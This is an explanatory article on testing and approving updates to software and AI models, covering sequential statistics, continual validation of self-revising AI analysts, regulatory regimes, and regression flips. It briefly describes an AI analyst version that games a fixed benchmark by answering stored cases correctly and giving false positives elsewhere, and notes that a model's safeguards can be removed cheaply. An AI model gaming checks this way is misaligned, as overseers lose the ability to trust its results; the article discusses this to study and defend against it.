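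For a service based on a language model, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts the model's weights, instructions and filters, and even the way the service routes requests, among the components. A change to any of them can make earlier evidence less relevant, as can a change in who uses the service or how evaluators judge its answers.

The weight can also come from a stated belief about whether things have got worse. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. The assessor is 80 percent confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Adverse conditions make up 14 percent of the winter scenarios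 but only 9 percent of the summer ones, which supports the second belief. The method then calculates the lowest confidence that any set of prior beliefs consistent with these statements would give.

In their example, 200 clean summer scenarios give 84.4 percent confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9 percent, roughly as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, so each winter scenario counts for about 0.12 of a summer one. Further winter driving would add less and less, because the stated beliefs limit what winter evidence can prove about summer. Most of the confidence also comes from those beliefs. By the 3/n rule, 200 clean scenarios alone would only support a claim that the car fails in less than 1.5 percent of scenarios.

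Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work. The "no worse" belief is harder to defend for an update. Weather records can show that summer is milder, but no comparable record exists for new code. Vendors revised or withdrew about 18 percent of the security patches that Beattie and colleagues studied, so 90 percent confidence in an ordinary patch might have been too high.

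#### The National Research Council's view

The National Research Council concluded in 2006 that combining data from different stages of a system's development has "a tremendous payoff" when evaluators do it correctly. Testers must assess dozens of performance measures for a major weapon system, each in many conditions, and no single stage produces enough data for all of them. Testers can also use data from earlier stages to learn which conditions matter and where to concentrate new trials.

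The council attached two conditions to using the old data. How much the data can contribute depends on how similar the stages are, and someone has to oversee and document the analysis, because prior information offers "considerable opportunities for abuse". For example, an office that needs a bound of 0.6 percent can work backwards and give the old data the weight of 0.3 that produces it. Fixing the weight before the new trials begin would prevent this, as would publishing the result for a weight of zero alongside the preferred result.

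Expert judgement is hard to avoid even then. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends estimating how much a new system's reliability will differ from the old one's, and says only experts can make that estimate. *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation* (2023) describes the mathematics for combining such judgements with test results, but the mathematics cannot correct an expert who is too optimistic.

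The council found in 2006 that military testers already used earlier results informally, but not routinely or as effectively as they could, and it recommended a pilot study. In 2023 the Pentagon was still paying for research on the problem. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), a report for DOT&E, mentions new methods for pooling results from contractors' tests, developmental tests, simulations and operational tests.

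### Looking often and updating often

Engineers tend to check live data as they arrive. Suppose they compare a new version with the old one every day for ten days and conclude that the two differ as soon as a test is significant at the 5 percent level. If the versions are equally good, each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is about 19 percent. It would be 40 percent if each check used only new data, but each day's total includes the data from the days before, so the results tend to agree.

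Engineers may roll back a harmless version because of a false alarm. They may also announce an improvement that does not exist because they stopped the trial on a day when the results happened to look good.

A simple correction is to make each check stricter. With ten planned checks, testing at about the 1 percent level each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 5 percent. Engineers can also make the early checks very strict and the final one close to the usual 5 percent, which suits a trial they expect to run to the end.

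Other sequential methods let engineers look as often as they like. One of them divides the probability of the data if the new version is worse by their probability if nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that this ratio will ever reach 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often anyone looks. In the canary group with background crashes, a new fault would cause 1.5 times as many crashes, so each crash multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and each day of running multiplies it by 0.09. With the fault present, a typical day has 7.2 crashes, so the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.7 a day and takes about six days to reach 20, which is slow if the crashes are dangerous. Pausing a rollout usually does little harm, so engineers watching for serious problems may reasonably accept more false alarms to get an earlier warning.

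#### Risk that builds up over many updates

An organisation that checks every update carefully can still release a harmful one. If each update has a 1 percent chance of introducing a harmful regression that the tests miss, the chance of at least one in 50 updates is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. A team that releases weekly reaches 50 updates in less than a year, while the F-35's maintenance software, with a release planned every six months, would take 25 years.

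Small losses can also build up. Suppose testers accept any version whose failure rate is no more than 1 percent higher than its predecessor's, a difference too small for most trials to detect. After 50 such updates, the failure rate could be 64 percent higher than at the start. Testers would see the decline if they also compared each version with a fixed reference.

### A guarantee that covers every future update

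*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, October 2026) proposes a way to limit this accumulated risk for AI agents that analyse data and reach a decision, such as whether to launch a new product feature. Developers keep changing these agents, and some agents revise themselves. The method is meant to keep the rate of false positives, such as launching a feature that does nothing, at or below 5 percent through an unlimited number of updates.

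Sun and colleagues call their method continual validation. Whenever someone proposes an update, the validator freezes the new version, then generates new artificial datasets in which the correct answer is always "no effect". It runs the new version on these datasets alongside a standard statistical analysis whose error rate has a known limit. It then uses the results to calculate an upper bound on the new version's false-positive rate in each simulated scenario. It deploys the new version only if every bound is at most 4.52 percent, and otherwise keeps the current one.

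Developers cannot tune a version to test data that is generated after the version is frozen. Sun and colleagues give the extreme example of a version that returns the correct answer on every stored test case and a false positive on everything else. It would get a perfect score on a fixed benchmark. A pipeline that reruns the same regression tests for years has a milder form of this weakness.

The method controls the accumulated risk by requiring more confidence for each successive update. The total risk of ever deploying a version above the limit is 0.5 percent. The method reserves 0.1 percent for errors about the standard analysis and divides the other 0.4 percent among all future updates, giving update number r the share

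0.004 × 6/(π²r²)

The first update receives about 0.24 percent, the tenth about 0.0024 percent and the fiftieth about 0.0001 percent. Because the sum of 1/r² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6, the shares never add up to more than 0.4 percent, even if the updates never end. The number of simulations an update needs grows only with the logarithm of its position in the sequence.

#### What the experiments found

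Sun and colleagues tried the method on two analysts. One decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body as a reference product does, and the other whether to launch a feature in a shopping app. In each of ten rounds, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one change intended to make the analyst detect real effects more often. The experimenters repeated the process 20 times for each way of deciding which changes to deploy.

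| Rule for deploying updates | Drug analyst: highest false-positive rate, or share of runs above 5% | Shopping-app analyst: highest false-positive rate, or share of runs above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy everything | 9.8% | 18.3% |
| Deploy if it detects more real effects | Above 5% in every run | 81.7% |
| Pass a fixed benchmark | Above 5% in a fifth of runs | Never above 4.52% |
| Continual validation | 4.5% | 4.4% |

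The second rule resembles what many developers do, and it performed badly because an analyst that reports effects more often will report more imaginary ones as well as more real ones. In one run, Claude proposed that the shopping-app analyst check its data every day, which raised the rate of false launches to 17 percent. The change failed continual validation. Claude then proposed a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusted the threshold on the last day, much like the sequential corrections described above.

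The stricter method kept most of the achievable power to detect useful changes. The drug analyst had 82 percent of the detecting power of an ideal process given accurate error rates for each version, and the shopping-app analyst had 96 percent. Even so, the shopping-app analyst detected only 21 percent of real improvements. The fixed benchmark also worked well for the shopping app, because the harmful updates happened to fail in scenarios it covered.

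#### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers only the scenarios the validator simulates. When Sun and colleagues tested deployed versions of the drug analyst in 690 other scenarios, the false-positive rate stayed at or below 5 percent in at least 666 and reached 5.8 percent in the worst one. The proof also assumes that real data resemble the simulated data and that the AI cannot tell them apart. An analyst that learns from each case must stop learning between updates, because any change to its memory creates a new version.

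The method suits statistical analysis because a simulator can generate data with a known correct answer with very little effort. Still, validating the first update from scratch takes about 28,000 simulated studies per scenario at the margin used for the shopping-app analyst. Comparing the update with the standard analysis reduces this to about 1,400 if the update adds no new positive decisions. A navy could run that many simulated drone attacks on a radar program, but not with a tired watch team, and it would have to show that the simulations resemble real attacks. In the experiments, fixed code carried out the analysts' calculations, so the results are weaker evidence about an AI that makes every judgement itself. Anthropic, which makes the model that proposed the updates, partly funded the work.

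### Why a large amount of live data can still mislead

Collecting more data makes an estimate more precise, but it does not correct an unfair comparison. Suppose that with the old version, units that maintain their equipment well have failures on 1 percent of missions, and other units have failures on 4 percent. An update raises both rates by half, to 1.5 and 6 percent. If the well-maintained units install it first, evaluators will compare their 1.5 percent with the other units' 4 percent. The update will appear to have cut failures by more than half, although it raised them in both groups, and data from more missions would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong conclusion.

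Comparing each unit with its own earlier record removes this problem but introduces another, because conditions change over time. A radar update installed in March may look like an improvement in June because the sea is calmer. An opponent may change tactics in the same week as an update, either for unrelated reasons or because the update worked. If the new software detects drones well and the enemy switches to missiles in response, more ships could be hit after a successful update.

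#### Failures that nobody reports

The records may also leave out many failures. F-35 pilots, for example, seldom report in-flight resets. If crews report one failure in five, 3,000 missions without a report support a claim of at most one failure in 200 missions, not one in 1,000. A change in reporting can be even more misleading than a low reporting rate. Crews often watch a new version more closely than an old one, so it may seem worse because they write down more of its faults. An update that logs its own errors will have the same effect.

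Some failures are also easier to notice than others. When a radar raises a false alarm, the crew investigates and finds nothing, but when the radar misses a drone that flies past without attacking, nobody learns of the mistake. An update that halves the false alarms but doubles the missed drones could therefore look like a clear improvement until a missed drone attacks.

#### When nobody knows the right answer

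A system's own actions can hide whether it was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that overrides a self-driving car's plans. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, it may have prevented one or braked for no reason. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, perhaps by replaying the recorded situation in a simulator. The result depends on assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted.

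The records therefore need enough detail for someone to judge each decision later. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions for every decision where possible. They cite a US trial of connected vehicles that recorded data ten times a second with synchronised video, which analysts later reviewed.

Salako and Muhammad also warn against logs that count failures without recording their type. In their invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are false alarms and two are missed dangers. If the log records only the total of four failures, an assessor can't tell whether all four were missed dangers. Using their statistical method, they find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

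Testers can create cases with known answers without taking a system out of service. A navy could fly its own unarmed drones towards a patrolling ship at unannounced times and count how many the crew misses. The crew would need a reliable way to avoid shooting at a friendly aircraft or dismissing a real attack as a test. For other systems, experts can review a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody complained about.

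### Releasing an update by lot

The best way to avoid unfair comparisons is to choose at random who receives the new version first. If a navy draws lots among its ships, careful crews are as likely to get the new version as the old one, and both groups sail in the same months and face the same opponents. Internet companies routinely assign new versions to users this way. The old version then serves as the baseline, and the National Research Council says it should remain the baseline throughout staged development. Evaluators should examine individual cases as well as overall rates, because two versions can fail equally often but on different cases.

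Random assignment reliably produces similar groups only when there are many ships. With 12 ships, a draw could easily put most of the good crews in one group. The navy can reduce this risk by pairing ships with similar crews and duties, then tossing a coin within each pair to decide which one gets the update. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in failures from 2 to 3 percent, the evaluators need about 3,800 missions in each group. At 200 missions a week across both groups, that takes 38 weeks, so a random release can detect large harms quickly but not small ones.

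Ships that fight together also affect one another. If an updated ship passes better radar tracks to a ship with the old software, both will perform well and the update will seem to make no difference. Randomly choosing whole groups of ships to receive the update avoids this, but it leaves even fewer units to compare.

#### When drawing lots is unacceptable

Assigning versions at random is easiest to defend when informed people are unsure which is better, because each group then has a reasonable chance of receiving the better one. Such uncertainty is common with a redesigned display or a new way of sorting alarms, which may help some users and confuse others.

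It is wrong to assign versions at random when there is strong evidence that one is much safer. A cleaner comparison does not justify leaving half of a fleet's ships with a known weakness that an enemy is exploiting, or half of a hospital's infusion pumps with a fault that causes overdoses. It is also wrong to give people a version that is probably more dangerous just to measure how much more dangerous it is.

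Consent is also harder to obtain than in an ordinary experiment. A patient can decline to join a trial and still receive treatment if the hospital can offer the older version. Sailors cannot realistically refuse the software on their ship, and civilians near a weapon have no say. The people running the trial therefore have a greater duty to keep the risk low. They should have a rollback ready, and an independent person with the authority to stop the trial should check the results using a sequential method.

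A shortage of time or technicians can force some units to wait for an update. The Army, for example, could not have updated every Patriot battery at once without losing its air defences. If all the units face similar danger, drawing lots is a fair way to decide the order, and it can also make the results more informative. If the danger differs, the most exposed units should go first, and the evaluators can draw lots among the rest.

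Evaluators who cannot assign updates at random may still find a rollout order that nobody chose with the results in mind. For example, if ships receive an update when they reach port, and the port schedule was set long before the update existed, the ships updated early and those updated late may be similar enough to compare. Evaluators should check this by comparing the two groups' performance before either received the update.

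## Which updates need a new approval, and who decides?

An authority approves the version of a system that it examined, and that approval may not cover later updates. If every change needed a new approval, users would wait months for small repairs, but if no change did, the software in use might soon have little in common with the version examined. US defence policy, US medical-device law, the UN's vehicle rules and the EU's AI Act each set a different threshold for when an update needs a new approval.

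### US defence: more risk, more testing

From 2020 to 2024, Pentagon policy required operational testers to test three kinds of change to systems already in the field. Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing* quotes them: capability upgrades, "alterations that materially change system performance", and alterations with a substantial risk of degrading a fielded capability if they fail. The third kind matters most for routine updates because it covers changes that add nothing new but might break something people depend on.

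The Pentagon replaced this policy in December 2024, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Administrative Changes to DODI 5000.89_DAFI 99-103, Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025). The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no newer replacement up to April 2026. The Pentagon now links follow-on testing to modifications in general and uses a risk assessment to decide how much testing to do. Programme managers must also agree with testers on what will trigger a new evaluation, such as a new mission or the passage of time. There is less room for judgement about compatibility, because an upgrade needs a certificate that it works with other systems before anyone fields it.

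The Pentagon has matched testing to risk since at least 2003, when its operational test office, DOT&E (2003), allowed the armed services to make their own testing and fielding decisions for software updates of up to moderate risk. Gilmore (2010), in *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems*, turned this approach into a scoring scheme. The scheme did not apply to weapons, and Gilmore, who directed the office at the time, doubted that it would help where failures can kill people. The Department of Defense cancelled the guidelines in 2024. Its current manual still requires a risk-based level of testing but contains no scoring scheme, so the 2010 scheme is now only an example of how to score risk.

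Under the scheme, operational testers list the ways an update could fail, including software faults, poor connections with other systems, inadequate training and weak security. They rate each risk from 1 to 3 for likelihood and from 1 to 3 for effect on the mission. The two ratings together determine the level of test.

| Likelihood | Minimal effect | Moderate effect | Severe effect |
|---|---|---|---|
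| Negligible | I | I | II |
| Possible | I | II | III |
| Likely | II | III | III |

At Level I, testers rely mainly on data from tests that are happening anyway. Level II adds an independent event in which typical users do their normal work. Level III is a full operational test, and DOT&E has to approve the plan. The riskiest item sets the level for the whole release.

Suppose engineers correct the margins on the bills that a military hospital prints. A fault is unlikely and would be a nuisance at worst, so the patch gets Level I. A larger release, like the billing component of the military's health records, gives front-desk staff new duties when they register patients. Software faults are possible and would have a moderate effect, which alone would call for Level II. But the staff are likely to make mistakes at first, also with a moderate effect, so the release gets Level III.

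Two rules made the scheme more cautious. Testers had to rate the likelihood high when in doubt, and any irreversible change needed at least Level II. If the margin patch also converted old records into a format the previous version could not read, it would need an independent test with users, however small the patch was.

The weak point is that the testers' ratings determine who approves the test plan. If they had rated mistakes by front-desk staff "possible" instead of "likely", the larger release would have dropped to Level II, and its test plan would not have needed DOT&E's approval. Gilmore guarded against this for major programmes by requiring DOT&E to approve the ratings too. He also told testers to ask how much the system had changed since its last full operational test, which could reveal the combined effect of many small patches, but he set no limit on the total change.

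### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to review the most common kind of application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to respond. That is a long time for software that the maker could improve every month by retraining it on new data.

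In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. A maker describes future changes when it applies for approval of the device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI software, which it issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, gives a plan three parts:

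- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, and states whether every device will receive them or only those at certain sites.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance, and a version that fails them should not go out.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

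A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives a hypothetical example of such a plan's limits. Software in an intensive-care unit monitors patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it. But suppose the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, and the maker wants to advertise this. The plan did not cover that claim, so the maker has to go back to the FDA, even though the software has improved.

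Devices have used these plans since before the 2022 law. In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists take images of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the agency singled out the maker's use of a change control plan.

The law also limits how far small changes can add up from one device to the next. The FDA clears many new devices because they are as safe and effective as an older one. A company may compare its device only with the version of the older device that the FDA cleared, not with versions that the older device's maker later changed under a plan. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than the last and still get clearance.

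The maker decides whether a change fits the plan, and the FDA might not examine that decision until it inspects the company or something goes wrong. The plan therefore has to be precise enough to check against test results. For example, the maker could promise to reduce false alarms without missing more than a stated share of emergencies, rather than to "improve accuracy," which could justify almost any change.

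### Vehicles: approving the maker's update system

UN Regulation No. 156, which came into force in January 2021, applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that use the UN's vehicle rules. It requires two approvals. An authority first audits the maker's procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates, called its software update management system, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority then approves each type of vehicle.

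Before each update, the maker must work out whether it affects any system that needed approval, such as the brakes or steering. If the update changes something the approval depends on, the maker must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. Otherwise the maker can release the update and keep a record of its reasoning. Inspectors can use the approved software's identification number to check what a car is running.

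For over-the-air updates, the regulation requires the car to have enough power to finish the installation and to recover if it fails. If installing the update could be dangerous, the maker must show how the car will be kept safe. If driving during the installation might be unsafe, the car must not move. Owners must be told beforehand what the update changes and which functions will be unavailable. If an installation fails or stops partway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

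These safeguards deal with updates that fail to install, but offer less protection against a faulty update that installs successfully, as the CrowdStrike file did in July 2024.

Tesla had a fault of this kind in October 2021 in the United States, where the UN regulation does not apply and makers certify their own vehicles. It sent a trial version of its driver-assistance software to owners who had signed up to test it. A communication fault between two chips could set off false collision warnings and make the car brake unexpectedly. Tesla reverted the software and released a corrected version within days. More than 99.8 percent of the 11,704 affected vehicles had the correction by the time Tesla reported a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

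No regulator had to approve either the faulty version or the repair, so Tesla could remove a dangerous fault quickly. The small group of volunteers limited the harm, much as a canary group would, but the fault also put other drivers at risk who had not volunteered.

### The EU AI Act: planned and unplanned changes

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider must assess a high-risk system before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not plan for it and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or if it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

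Like the FDA, the EU allows for planned changes. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A provider could therefore plan to retrain its hiring software each year within stated error limits. It would need a new assessment if it began selling the software for choosing which employees to dismiss, even if the code stayed the same.

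The arrangement is looser than the American one because providers assess most kinds of high-risk systems themselves. A provider may therefore decide what counts as a planned change, whether the change stayed within the plan, and whether the result complies. National authorities can investigate afterwards.

The Act also has rules for testing on real people before a system goes on the market. As adopted in 2024, it requires the provider of a high-risk system to submit a test plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to respond. In countries that allow it, the test counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond in time. A test can last up to six months and be extended once for the same length of time. Participants generally have to consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These rules fit a new product, or a version different enough to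 count as one, more clearly than they fit a staged rollout of a small update to a product already on sale.

Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A high-risk system that is on the market before its duties begin generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Companies therefore don't have to rebuild old products immediately, but they also have a reason to delay an update that would make a product safer.

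Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate duties and need no approval before release. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model still counts as the same model if its original provider trains it further, so the provider updates the existing documentation rather than starting again. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Computing power is easy to count but is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, because removing a model's safeguards can take far less than 1 percent of the original amount.

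### Approving each version or approving the process

The four schemes combine two designs. An authority can examine the version that people will use, or it can examine the process that will produce future versions and let the maker follow it.

| | A new approval or test is needed when | Who first classifies the update |
|---|---|---|
| US defence | The risk assessment calls for one | Operational testers |
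| US medical devices | The change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and no approved plan covers it | The maker |
| Vehicles under UN rules | The update changes something on which the vehicle's approval depends | The maker, under an audited system |
| EU high-risk AI | An unplanned change affects compliance, or the purpose changes | The provider |

A major advantage of approving each version is that an outsider examines the software itself. Operational pilots found regressions in the F-35's software that the contractor's process should have caught, and an auditor reading a description of that process might have found nothing wrong. Version approval also works better for unexpected changes, because nobody has to predict what the next update will contain.

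The main objection is that approval arrives too late. If a review takes 90 days and a new version appears every month, the authority always approves software that is three versions old. Makers may respond by saving up changes for a few large releases, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a fault. They may also leave a known fault unfixed because fixing it would mean another review.

Approving the maker's process instead of each update lets a repair go out in days. It can also be more rigorous in one respect, because the maker has to commit to tests and pass marks before it knows the results. Some updates are also too frequent to review individually. Reviewing each of CrowdStrike's files would have defeated their purpose, but an auditor who looked at how the company released them might have asked why there was no staged rollout.

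But an authority that approves a process has to trust the maker to follow it, and people under pressure skip steps, as the technician at Knight Capital skipped a server. A sound process can also let through a long series of small losses, because each loss is within the limits. The authority can only set limits on dangers that it or the maker has thought of.

Process approval therefore suits changes that are narrow, easy to measure and easy to reverse, such as retuning an alarm. If an update changes the system's purpose or cannot be undone, an authority should examine the updated version itself. For the small changes in between, the authority could require a full test against the originally approved version once a year.

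The authority could also pick one release in ten at random and examine it fully. If a maker broke its own rules in ten releases, the chance of picking at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. This would take a tenth of the work of examining every release, and the maker would not know in advance which ones the authority would pick.

The Pentagon has been moving cautiously towards repeated, smaller tests. GAO made 13 recommendations for revising the Pentagon's test policies, including that it test in iterations and collect users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

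### Whether the decision-maker is independent

Each of these designs needs someone who can refuse a release without damaging their own career or budget. In US defence, DOT&E, which reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, fills much of that role. It must approve the plans of the services' own test agencies before they can start testing a programme on its oversight list, though it does not command those agencies.

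In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended its contractor support within seven days. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how it could be efficient to "gut" the office that checks whether equipment is safe for the troops.

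The case for a smaller office is reasonable. Each service has its own operational test agency, which reports to the head of the service rather than the programme office, so some testing would remain independent even without DOT&E. A second review also takes time. In November 2025 Hegseth defended his wider reforms by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Accepting more acquisition risk can be the right choice when troops are waiting for a repair.

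Shrinking the office does not remove the approvals it has to give, which weakens the argument. A programme on the oversight list still cannot begin its operational test until DOT&E has approved the plan, and DOT&E now has fewer people to read it. The office can solve that problem by taking programmes off the list, but then the service that wants the system also makes the final decision on how to test it.

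DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. These figures come from a GAO audit of June 2026, described in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight, so not all of the fall is a loss. By September 2025 the office had recovered to 45 positions, compared with 126 authorised civilian positions before the cuts. That is nearly four programmes per position, up from about two.

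The gap is widest for programmes on a fast route that skips some of the usual steps. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them, yet in February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of about 110. Its staff told GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid tests the law requires. They also said they now had to cover subjects outside their expertise, and that electronic warfare was a particular gap. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults. It did not identify a case of this, but such cases would also be harder to find with fewer people looking.

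In August 2026 the office removed its annual reports from public view, including old ones that had been online for years. Readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that public reports help get critical faults fixed before they injure or kill anyone. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors federal spending, found it "suspicious" that the department had cut the office before proposing a $1.5 trillion budget.

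The official's concern is serious for new reports, since a list of uncorrected faults in a ship's radar would interest any opponent, but it is much weaker for reports that anyone could have copied years ago. The department could withhold the most sensitive details and still publish which versions it tested, whether they passed, and which ones troops were using before testing finished. Most of what outsiders know about the testing of updates to Aegis and the F-35 comes from these reports.

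## Why is a new version of an AI model harder to test than ordinary software?

The approval rules for updates all depend on someone working out what has changed. For ordinary software, engineers can often do this by tracing which functions use the altered code. For example, they can check that a new map display shares little with the radar's detection code.

Engineers can't trace the effects of a change through an AI model as they can through ordinary software. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of weights, each answer depends on a great many of them, and retraining changes many at once. Engineers who retrain a model to recognise a new type of drone can't list in advance which behaviours will stay the same, so they have to run the new version to find out.

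The difference is one of degree, since ordinary software can also have distant side effects, as Knight Capital's reused flag showed. A model update is any change to a deployed model's weights, instructions, safeguards or serving software that can alter its behaviour. Some updates are easy to contain. If engineers add a filter that blocks some requests and passes on the rest unaltered, they can test the filter separately, and the model will treat the remaining requests as it did before. A new sentence in the model's standing instructions is harder to isolate because the model processes it with every request, though engineers can limit its effects by adding it only to requests on one subject.

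### Cases that only the new version gets wrong

Retraining can change a model's answers even when the data and the design stay the same. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image-recognition models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both labelled 78.3 percent of the test images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4 percent of the images. Yan and colleagues estimated that replacing one model with the other would cause new mistakes on about 5 percent of images without improving average accuracy.

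A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose testers run two versions of a drone-recognition model on the same 1,000 recorded radar tracks. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 920.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

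McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. It ignores the 880 tracks on which the versions did equally well and uses only the 120 on which one was right and the other wrong. If neither version were better, these should split about evenly. The statistic is the squared difference between the two kinds of flip, divided by their total:

(70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 3.3

The test statistic has to reach about 3.84 to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the testers have some evidence of an improvement, but less than they normally require.

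The same rise in accuracy, from 90 to 92 percent, can result from very different numbers of flips.

| Negative flips | Positive flips | McNemar's statistic | Share of the new version's 80 errors that are negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20.0 | 0% |
| 5 | 25 | 13.3 | 6% |
| 50 | 70 | 3.3 | 63% |
| 80 | 100 | 2.2 | 100% |

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) compares updates to language-processing models using the measure in the last column, which is the proportion of the new version's errors that the old version did not make.

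The effect of 50 negative flips depends on which cases they involve. If they are scattered among merchant ships, birds and drones of every kind, the crew may hardly notice them. But suppose the 1,000 tracks include 60 drones flying just above the waves, and all 50 flips are among them. The old version recognised 55 of these drones and the new one recognises five. The new version is still more accurate overall, but a ship facing low-flying drones would be much safer with the old one, and an opponent who discovered the weakness would send more of these drones.

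Testers should also check how easily an attacker could fool the new version. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a second kind of regression, in which an update makes a model less robust to attack on particular inputs. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this, because it uses inputs that nobody has altered to fool the model.

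### Training a model to keep its correct answers

Engineers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one. Simple imitation also copies the old model's mistakes, so Yan and colleagues developed a method called focal distillation. It penalises the new model for departing from the old model's output, with a penalty six times as large for training examples that the old model got right. They tested it by training the same model design twice on a standard set of photographs.

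| Method | New model's error rate | Negative flips, as a share of all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Simple imitation | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Average of 16 models | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Focal distillation removed more than 60 percent of the negative flips with a very small loss of accuracy. Averaging 16 models worked even better, but it takes about 16 times as much computation each time someone uses the system. Yan and colleagues consider it impractical at large scale.

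Avoiding negative flips sacrificed much more accuracy when the update brought a real improvement. When Yan and colleagues replaced a small model with a larger one trained on more data, ordinary training cut the error rate from 35.3 to 23.8 percent, with negative flips on 3.6 percent of images. Focal distillation reduced the flips to 2.3 percent but left the error rate at 28.6 percent. For each new mistake it prevented, it corrected nearly five fewer old mistakes than ordinary training did. This is worthwhile only if a new mistake does about five times as much harm as an old one.

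Training the new model from the old model's weights, rather than from scratch, did not prevent negative flips either. Yan and colleagues also could not reliably predict which images would flip. Models tended to be uncertain about the images that flipped, but they were also uncertain about many that did not.

These experiments used models that choose one label from a fixed list. A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, so testers need a rule for judging answers before they can count flips. Many organisations rent a language model from the company that trains it. They can't use focal distillation, but they can count the flips in each new version before deciding whether to accept it.

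### When a more accurate model makes its users less effective

People who work with a model learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The model is 95 percent accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. A new version is 98 percent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so she trusts predictions that she should now question.

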